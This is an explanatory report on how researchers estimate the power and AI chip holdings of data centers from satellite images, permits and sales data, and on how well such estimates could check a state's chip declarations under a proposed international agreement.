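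From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a row. The substation connects the site to the electrical grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot full of cables and metal frames, but in China it is often inside a building.

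*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It also says that analysts may not be able to find data centers from images alone unless they already know roughly where to look. A site that nobody has written about could therefore be missing from the database even if it is clearly visible in the images.

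### Permits and repeated images

Companies that build data centers in the United States have to file documents with local authorities, many of which publish them online. The air quality permit is especially useful. Backup diesel generators pollute, so the permit normally lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough measure of the site's peak power. But some of the largest AI data centers have much less backup, and a researcher who relied on the permit alone would underestimate their peak power. Applications may also contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned.

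Permits describe plans, which can change, while images show what a company has built so far. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images, but each pixel is ten meters wide. That is enough detail to date land clearing and new buildings but not to count cooling fans, which requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

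The researchers compare as many sources as they can find. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of the total power of each building, some based on direct reports and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. Even at this site, one of the best documented in the world, the estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), with the highest 37 percent above the lowest. The researchers settled on 147 MW.

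### From fans to chips

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the researchers first want to know a site's power but often have little direct information about it. The size of the cooling system is a good guide to the computers' power, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. The model estimates how much heat one unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it takes up. The researchers then calculate:

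IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. The researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have better information.

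One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By a standard industry conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies:

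144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but the permit confirms only the cooling capacity, which lies between IT power and total facility power. If total facility power is 1.2 times IT power, the building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW, or less if Google installed spare towers.

When a company discloses how many chips it has and of what type, the researchers can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

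IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

They set the IT overhead, which covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, at 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose the numbers. Usually the researchers have to work backward from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

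The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, the researchers use a combined factor of 1.74 for the two overheads. A data center with 100 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts would then hold about 57,500 chips. Multiplying that number by the speed of each chip gives the site's capacity in H100e.

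To decide which chips to assume at a site, the researchers use Epoch AI's estimates of who owns which chips, and assume that a chip starts running about three months after its sale. For a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025, for example, they assume Nvidia B200s. Some of the ownership estimates came from the data center research itself, including those for xAI (now called SpaceXAI) and part of those for Amazon. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers use only the ownership figures they obtained in other ways.

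Even a disclosed number can be ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name "GB200" for a module that contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry often use it for one chip. In late 2025, Epoch AI's notes on SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis said that 110,000 GB200s were running, based partly on posts by Elon Musk. The database listed the site's capacity as about 280,000 H100e, which is correct if each GB200 was one chip but half the true capacity if Musk meant the two-chip module.

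### How accurate the estimates are

The method can fail badly if the researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they used the model for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. This gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which are less efficient.

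Epoch AI's June 2026 data lists the first stage of the Wisconsin site at about 450,000 H100e. If that stage has the same ratio of computing capacity to power as Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, it needs about 370 MW of IT power, so the first answer was probably about four times too high. The researchers caught the mistake because the answer was absurd, but a 50 percent error would have been much easier to miss.

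Even when the equipment is identified correctly, its capacity remains uncertain. Judging by specifications, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it, including the fan speed, which an image does not show. The errors found so far have been smaller. In the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

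This range probably understates the model's errors, because Epoch AI found larger errors at first and then tuned the model using the same reference data. Some of the reference figures are also estimates themselves. A more cautious guide is Epoch AI's expectation that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW.

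Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its computing capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value for sites that have held the record as the world's largest, and within a factor of 1.5 for the rest. The range is narrower for record holders because the researchers have studied them more closely and there is often more public information about them. To see how much these errors could affect the growth trend, the researchers altered the data at random 1,000 times. The capacity of the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year in the original data and between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold in most of the altered versions.

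Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which relied heavily on data center size, was too high by more than these margins. Unrelated errors at individual sites would partly cancel out in a company's total, so an error this large suggests a mistake that affected many sites, such as assuming too many chips in each building.

Forecasts are less reliable than measurements of existing buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced the database, forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. According to Epoch's later data, the site had the equivalent of 560,000 H100s in early April. It now has about twice that, with 946 MW of IT power, so it was probably still well short of 1 GW two months after the forecast date.

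### How much of the world the database covers

Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that the database has recorded. It has roughly tripled in 13 months, even though global capacity was growing quickly.

| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | Not given | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 96 | 46% (90% CI 30% to 79%) |

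The September figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a list of the institute's research on the subject. The March figure shows how the researchers calculate coverage. They divided the 5.2 million H100e then in operation in the database by the estimated 20.2 million that companies had sold by the end of 2025, which gives 26 percent. They left out chips sold in the first three months of 2026 because they assumed that these were not yet running.

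Coverage is therefore one uncertain estimate divided by another, which helps explain the wide interval for December. At the low end, the database would be missing 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and at the high end only 21 percent. If the researchers overestimate the capacity of the sites they know about, coverage will look better than it is. Chips that a company has bought but not installed make coverage look worse, because the database then seems to be missing data centers.

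The data published with the March calculation include an entry named "TEST for cooling quantities", which repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site. If the researchers counted this entry, it raised the total by only about 1 percent.

The researchers look for the largest data centers first, and they accept smaller ones abroad than in the United States to get a better geographic balance, so the 96 sites are not a random sample. Coverage may be much higher in one country than in another, which means that roughly doubling the capacity of a country's sites in the database would not give a reliable estimate of its total.

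### Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia

Public permits vary by country and are often missing, so researchers must sometimes rely mainly on images. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI measured one of China's largest AI data centers. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling at all. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so the researchers concluded that powerful AI chips were unlikely to be there. The west and south zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment. The cooling model put the combined IT power of these four buildings at 286 MW.

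The researchers also had to judge which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had colored "ghosts" around them, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the evidence for each building.

| Date | Evidence | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 42 MW |
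| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 170 MW |
| December 22, 2026 (forecast) | Local government announced a completion filing for Building 2 in September; Epoch AI allowed three months to install servers | 216 MW |

In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but no vapor was visible and a crane still stood over the building, so the researchers did not yet count it.

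The forecast total of 216 MW for all four buildings is lower than the cooling model's 286 MW because the researchers assumed that servers fill only about 76 percent of the racks. That percentage was reported for the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone, not for Huawei's buildings. If Huawei has filled every rack, the three buildings now running have about 224 MW of IT power instead of 170.

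No image shows the chips, so the researchers used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips start running four months after they are sold. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% CI 36,000 to 141,000). The top of this range is almost four times the bottom, a much wider margin than for the number of buildings or even their power.

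Cottier and Bye find the result plausible because it would mean that Horinger had used about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold so far. This is a weak test because both numbers depend on Epoch AI's sales estimates. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates a second site's capacity at 123,000 H100e, which would require about 160,000 more of the same chips. Together the two sites would hold more than the 200,000 Ascends that the US Commerce Department estimated for all of 2025. This would be good evidence that the department's figure was too low if the chips could be identified from the images, but the researchers inferred the type of chip from the disputed sales estimates. Huawei could also have made some of the chips in early 2026.

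The ranking of China's largest sites is uncertain too. In June 2026, Epoch AI's data listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100e. In November, among the sites they had reviewed in depth, Cottier and Bye named only Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's Wuhu site as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The gap between Horinger and the largest American site is much clearer, because that site, Colossus 2, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity.

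A permit might also have shown what Huawei plans to build next. The researchers could see one more building under construction in August 2026. Based on how long similar buildings took, they expect it to open in February 2028. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings.

### Checking what companies announce

Analysts can use satellite images to check a company's statements even without estimating its chips. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In October 2024, Khazna announced that construction had begun, and a satellite image from the day before shows disturbed ground at the site. In April 2025, the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the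 steel frame appears to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the first phase.

The same report describes aerial photographs from April 2025 that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, although by the federation's account xAI's permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Turbines are well suited to this kind of check because they stand outdoors and their number can be compared with the number a permit allows.

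The trained image analyst who wrote the report had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report's favorable view of Epoch AI's method is not an outside review. The report still concludes that images are better for tracking construction than for tracking what happens afterward, because a finished data center changes little on the outside. Images taken before the roof goes on are a partial exception, since they may show how many rows of racks the building will hold.

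### Inventories built from published reports

Before Epoch AI used satellite images, it helped build an inventory of AI supercomputers mainly from what owners had published. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, using company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and internet searches. They estimated that the inventory covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025.

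Coverage depended on how much each owner published. The researchers found about 43 percent of the chips that Meta was reported to own, but only 3 percent of ByteDance's and none of Apple's or Tencent's. They found 20 to 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Nvidia sells to many customers and benefits from publicity about their projects, whereas Google used its TPUs internally and had little reason to describe more than a few large systems. Satellite images depend less on what owners publish, and by June 2026 Epoch AI's newer database listed 16 Google sites.

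Chinese data were harder to use. Announcements often left out the type or number of chips, gave one total for several sites, or counted server racks, which the researchers could not easily convert into chips. Owners also had reason to be secretive, because the United States had imposed sanctions after some earlier announcements. China stopped submitting systems to the international ranking in 2022. Even so, Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found 10 to 20 percent of Chinese capacity, about the same share as for the world.

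SemiAnalysis sells a much larger inventory, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 facilities and over 200 companies. Another version of the product page puts the number of facilities at more than 6,000. The firm uses many of the same kinds of evidence as Epoch AI, along with property records and freedom of information requests, and uses software to help read satellite images. Many of the facilities may be ordinary data centers, so the total is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 96.

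SemiAnalysis also says it can identify who uses each site and, for OpenAI and Anthropic, how much of each building's power goes to training models and how much to running them. If that is accurate, it fills one of the largest gaps in Epoch AI's inventory. But customers receive SemiAnalysis's inventory as a spreadsheet under a separate contract, and the product page gives no margin of error. Outsiders have to take SemiAnalysis's figures largely on trust, unlike Epoch AI's calculation for Horinger, which they can follow and dispute.

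### What images cannot settle

Small sites are the most likely to be missing from the database. Epoch AI says that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power, and some are inside existing office or industrial buildings. One hundred unknown sites of 50 MW each would have 5 GW of IT power, a third as much as all the sites in the database combined.

Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, uses a standard design with no obvious cooling fans outside. The cooling model does not cover this design, though one such data center can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

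Cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site could use. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Heat-sensing satellites might eventually help measure actual use. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details 3.5 meters across, but the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research.

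Even a perfect measurement of power would leave the number and type of chips uncertain. The table compares Epoch AI's current estimates for five sites.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | Nvidia |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 | Nvidia |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 | Amazon Trainium |
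| Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 | Huawei Ascend |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | Huawei Ascend |

If Bayin Ulanqab had the same chips as Abilene, it would have about 270,000 H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate, which assumes the site runs on Ascends. That assumption is weaker than it is for Horinger, where Huawei very likely uses its own chips. Epoch AI names ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips at Bayin Ulanqab, and ByteDance has also bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

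The users of sites outside China can also be hard to identify, because AI developers often keep their rental arrangements secret. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is the fifth-largest site in the database by IT power, with 473 MW. In June 2026, Epoch AI's data listed neither the owner nor the user of the site's chips.

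## How well these records could test a state's declaration of its chips

No treaty obliges a state to declare its AI chips, but researchers have proposed several ways to collect this information. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a February 2024 summary of a report by nineteen experts, describes an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors would check the registry regularly, and each chip could carry a unique identifier. The registry would show how much computing power each country and company held at any time, but the experts warned that it could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

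The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists things an agreement could verify, including the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their location. It also describes a scheme where developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that owns the computers would confirm the notice before letting the developer use them. Cloud companies would then serve as a kind of third-party check, but the check would be weak for a developer such as Google, which has its own data centers and would be confirming its own notices.

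*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under its draft agreement, led by the United States and China, each state would have 120 days to send an international technical body a register of every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would give the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

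### What outsiders could do

The draft agreement gives public trackers no formal role. Scher and colleagues mention open sources as one way to locate chips, and suggest that governments fund trial projects using these sources or satellite data. But states would send the register to the technical body, which would share it with the United States and China and protect the commercial and state secrets in it, so outside researchers would probably never see it. SIPRI's staff can compare their list with the UN Register because the UN publishes states' reports. For chips, governments would have to make the comparison themselves, using public databases alongside their own intelligence.

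Whistleblowers would have a clearer role, because the draft promises protection and asylum to employees, suppliers and others who report hidden chips. It also forbids states to interfere with one another's satellites or conceal things from them. Private researchers would have no such guarantee, but anyone who buys commercial images could also see a site that a state leaves visible to government satellites.

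Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a larger role for independent evidence in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They studied inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties and recommend a monitoring network that would use power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and readings that operators share voluntarily. An anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. They favor this because states have historically not requested inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron.

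Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The two countries would be the first members of its executive council, and every member would have to consent to an inspection.

### China's published total

China already publishes a national total for AI computing power, although not under any agreement. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), gives 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the equivalent of 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026. That is an increase of 18 percent in three months, so any outside estimate has to be for the same date as the official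 figure.

The comparison also depends on which number format the total refers to, because an H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

| Assumed format | One H100 | China, end of 2025 | China, end of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 petaflops | 1.6 million H100e | 1.9 million H100e |
| 8-bit | 1.979 petaflops | 0.8 million H100e | 0.95 million H100e |

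Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If China's official total refers to 16-bit operations, it is about a fifth below that estimate, a gap that uncertainty about smuggling could easily explain. If it refers to 8-bit operations, about 1.2 million H100e appear to be missing. An outsider who wrongly assumed 8-bit operations could therefore accuse China of leaving out more than half of its chips.

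Using the wrong list for comparison can produce a far larger gap. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that the March total was more than 6,000 times China's computing power on the Top500 list, and that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool". Most of that gap comes from differences in what the two sources count, because the Top500 ranks individual supercomputers by a test of 64-bit calculations and China stopped submitting systems in 2022.

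Estimates also differ in whether they include rented computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of about 2.7 million H100e that includes Chinese companies' access to Western clouds. It then estimates that China's AI industry needs 2.8 million. The match is weak support for either figure, because the author already knew the first one and admitted to a good deal of guesswork. Even a complete declaration of chips on Chinese territory would be well below both numbers.

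### Sorting an invented declaration

Suppose a state declares every data center that holds AI chips, with the number and type of chips at each. The five classes that Laurance and colleagues used for arms transfers in 1992 would also work for comparing this declaration with an outside database.

| Class of record | Invented example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The database counts the chips, but the declaration's rules exclude them | Servers in groups of 16 H100e or fewer | The state followed the rules |
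| Both list the site, with similar numbers | 50,000 chips declared, 47,000 estimated | None needed |
| Both list the site, with different numbers | 40,000 chips declared, 80,000 estimated | The state counted modules of two chips as one |
| Only the declaration lists the site | A cluster in an old university building | Nobody had written about it |
| Only the database lists the site | A large building with running fans | The building holds ordinary servers |

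The 1992 study counted numbers within 10 percent of each other as a match, but that rule would be too strict for data centers. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, with overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally likely, only about 30 percent of the estimates would be within 10 percent of the truth, so most correct declarations would be counted as mismatches.

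Many sites would probably appear only in the declaration because Epoch AI's database, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Researchers could learn a lot from the declaration's entries for these sites, as SIPRI learned of Bulgarian artillery for Syria from Bulgaria's return, but they could not confirm them.

A site that appears in the database but not in the declaration would deserve the most attention. The government could reply that the servers there did not contain AI chips, or that the operator had not installed them by the date of the declaration. Satellite images could not show whether the servers contained AI chips, and might not show when they were installed. Unlike the UN Register in 1992, a chip agreement would need a procedure for asking governments about mismatches, because even honest declarations would often differ from an outside database.

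### Illustration: a site declared at 170 MW

Suppose a state declared that a data center had 170 MW of IT power, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site. Dividing and multiplying that figure by 1.4 gives a range of about 121 to 238 MW. Only an independent estimate outside that range would be inconsistent with the declaration.

The next table shows how often an estimate would exceed 238 MW if the site were larger than declared, assuming lognormal errors centered on the true value.

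| True IT power | Chance that the estimate exceeds 238 MW |
|---|---|
| 170 MW, as declared | 10% |
| 204 MW, 20% more | 28% |
| 238 MW, 40% more | 50% |
| 340 MW, twice as much | 91% |

The test would therefore usually expose a site twice as large as declared, but half the time it would miss one that was 40 percent larger. With the same mix of chips as Horinger, the extra 68 MW would power about 32,000 H100e.

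A state could hide more computing capacity by misstating the type of chip at a site than by misstating the site's power. A 170 MW site would have about 81,000 H100e if it used the same Huawei chips as Horinger, but about 210,000 if it used the same Nvidia chips as OpenAI's Abilene site. An analyst with an exact measurement of the site's power could still miss this difference.

A misunderstanding about what the declared power figure covers could also look like a false declaration. If the state meant 170 MW of total facility power, and the site used 1.4 times as much power as its computers, the IT power would be 121 MW. That is at the edge of the range, so a small error in the estimate could make a truthful declaration look suspicious.

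Several sites together give a better test than one. For ten sites of equal size with unrelated errors, the estimated total would be within about 11 percent of the true total 80 percent of the time. A state that understated all ten by a wide margin would be easy to catch. The advantage disappears if the researchers make the same mistake at every site, for example by misjudging a cooling system that all ten use.

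False alarms would be a problem if each one led to an inspection. About ten of every 100 correctly declared sites would look too large by this test. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 inspections of suspected sites in a state each year, so checking these ten would use about half of that limit.

### Illustration: a national total

Suppose a state declares a total of 1.2 million H100e. This is roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025, but the declaration is again invented. Suppose also that outside researchers have found sites with 552,000 H100e, or 46 percent of the declared total. That is the same as Epoch AI's estimated coverage of the world's AI computing power, which has a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Applying that interval to this state gives:

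552,000 ÷ 0.79 = about 700,000 H100e

552,000 ÷ 0.30 = 1.84 million H100e

The state could therefore have 640,000 more H100e than it declared without contradicting the site data. The real uncertainty would probably be greater, because coverage of one country can differ a lot from global coverage.

Smuggling estimates provide another test. Suppose the state received as many smuggled chips as Epoch AI estimates China did, and declared none of them.

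| Evidence | Undeclared H100e | True total, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Known sites, lowest coverage | 640,000 | 1.84 million |
| Smuggling, low end | 290,000 | 1.49 million |
| Smuggling, median | 660,000 | 1.86 million |
| Smuggling, high end | 1.6 million | 2.8 million |

Adding the site figure to the smuggling figures would count some chips twice, since smuggled chips may be at the sites that researchers haven't found.

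The site data could not show that this declaration was false. The smuggling evidence could give good reason to doubt it, because even the low end of the range is well above zero, but it could not show where the missing chips were. The government might not know either, since smugglers and their customers may not have told it.

How much such a gap matters depends on the purpose of the declaration. A total that is too low by a third could still give other states a fair idea of which countries have the most computing power. The draft agreement needs much greater accuracy, because it would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 12 days. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. An undeclared stock of 640,000 H100e would be 640 times that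 size.

### Are chips easier to track than arms?

Chips are easier to track than arms in some ways. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Nvidia and Broadcom publish accounts every quarter, whereas SIPRI has to piece together deals from many exporters. The largest data centers are also much easier to see than a shipment of howitzers.

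Few companies sell AI chips, which allows a test that SIPRI cannot apply to arms. If every state declared its chips, the declared total should roughly equal the number companies had sold, minus those that had broken. A large shortfall would show that at least one state had left chips out, even if the exporter and importer had agreed to hide the sale.

But this test would be too imprecise to expose a false declaration by most states. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales outside China was 7 percent below the company's own figure. A 7 percent error in the world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be 1.4 million H100e, more than the state in the illustration declared in total.

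Other features make chips harder to track. They are small and easy to resell, so a record of the first buyer soon goes out of date. The total also changes quickly. At the growth rate Epoch AI finds, each quarter's sales are about 25% larger than the last, so an annual return like the UN Register's would be badly out of date by the time it appeared.

A state's companies can also use chips located in other countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could avoid checks on where hardware is located by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. An accurate declaration of a country's chips could therefore greatly understate the computing power available to its companies. Arms registers seldom face this problem, because armies rarely operate tanks remotely from another country.

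Domestic production creates another gap. SIPRI can ignore weapons that a country designs and builds for its own forces, but a test of chip holdings has to include chips made domestically. For China, that means relying on estimates of Huawei's output that differ by a factor of four.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. This dual use matters less for checking a declaration, because inspectors can count chips without judging what they are for. But the civilian uses mean that private companies own many of the chips and have commercial reasons to keep the details secret.

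Governments may want secrecy too. Laurance and colleagues cite a 1993 Australian paper which said that defense ministries could be expected to disclose major arms transfers but withhold details of military bases and stocks of sensitive items. A government that regards its data centers as strategic assets might also withhold a site-by-site list of chips.

Overall, the evidence is better for chips than for arms when estimating the world total and finding the largest sites. But it is probably no better for estimating a single country's total, especially if that country makes its own chips and publishes little.

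### How independent are the trackers?

Epoch AI's databases depend on one another. Although the researchers try to avoid circular reasoning, one mistaken assumption about chip sales could affect their estimates of who owns the chips, which chips a site has and how much of the world the data center database covers. If these databases all matched a state's declaration, that would not amount to several independent confirmations.

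These records also rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Listed companies have to report their revenue, but much of the useful detail is voluntary. For example, according to Epoch AI, Crusoe, which built the Abilene data center, gave information about the site's power and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Companies could stop disclosing this at any time, and a government that wanted to hide its total could encourage them to stop.

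Researchers would still have satellite images, permits and customs records. They could measure cooling equipment, but they would have fewer sites with known chip numbers to test their model against, and would often have to guess the type of chip. Customs data can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a chip maker's accounts. For example, Epoch AI found that China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China.

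Laurance and colleagues worried that governments might coordinate their UN returns before filing them, which would make cross-checking useless. Cross-checking chip declarations could fail even if governments don't coordinate. If a company gives the same wrong figure to its government and to the public, the declaration and the outside estimate will match.

A government that disliked a finding by SIPRI or Epoch AI could also use the institute's funding to question its motives. The Swedish parliament provides most of SIPRI's funding, and Sweden is an arms exporter, ranked eleventh in SIPRI's figures for 1992. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that has relied largely on philanthropic grants, but OpenAI, a company it tracks, funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. This funding doesn't show that either institute's data are biased. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral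 international secretariat would be harder to dismiss as political.

Epoch AI publishes its formulas, a spreadsheet of errors in its cooling model and the code behind its coverage estimate, while SIPRI keeps its sources and the workings behind its estimates in internal files. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also gives the date, cause and size of the double count that added about 1 million H100e to its total. SIPRI replaces its whole dataset each year, so readers usually have to compare two releases to find out how a country's figures have changed.

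SIPRI's main advantage is that outsiders have had more than fifty years to find faults in its list, compared with less than a year for Epoch AI's chip sales estimates. Because Epoch AI often corrects its data, it is important to save a dated copy before a declaration appears. Otherwise, researchers might revise an estimate to match the declaration, and a later reader could mistake the match for confirmation.

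### Large sites and small ones

A state very probably could not keep a very large site secret. At the sites Epoch AI had tracked by November 2025, construction took between one year and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW of total power, which gives satellites many chances to photograph the work. The finished site still needs large cooling units and a substation. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100e.

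Public researchers have a harder task because they usually learn of a site from the news before they look for it in images. They could miss a large site in a country with a tightly controlled press. They could also find the building but not recognize it, since some designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Governments with their own satellites and other intelligence depend less on published leads, so these problems limit public trackers more than detection in general.

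Small sites are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to foreign inspectors for clusters of different sizes. The table compares their ratings of satellite and aerial images with the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's training limit.

| Cluster size | Time to reach the limit | Satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 3 hours | Very useful |
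| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | No rating |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | No rating |

Small sites may hold few of the world's chips, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that inspectors could register most chips quickly by starting with the largest clusters. They based this on the inventory by Pilz and colleagues, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity and probably missed small sites more often than large ones. An agreement could also lead to more chips at small sites, because a state that wanted to hide chips would have a reason to spread them out.

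Hiding many chips in small sites would involve many people. An undeclared stock of 640,000 H100e would fill 640 sites of 1,000 H100e, each needing staff, suppliers and electricity. Any of the staff or suppliers could become a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues also rate sales and supply records as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100e, because the method involves tracing chips rather than finding buildings.

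Sales records are less useful for checking a state that makes its own chips, since it may control the factory, the seller and the buyer. Foreign governments would then depend on informants and inspections. Each added site would increase the risk of a leak, which should deter the state from hiding hundreds of thousands of chips. That risk would deter it much less from hiding a single cluster of 1,000 chips, which is enough to break the draft's training limit in less than two weeks.
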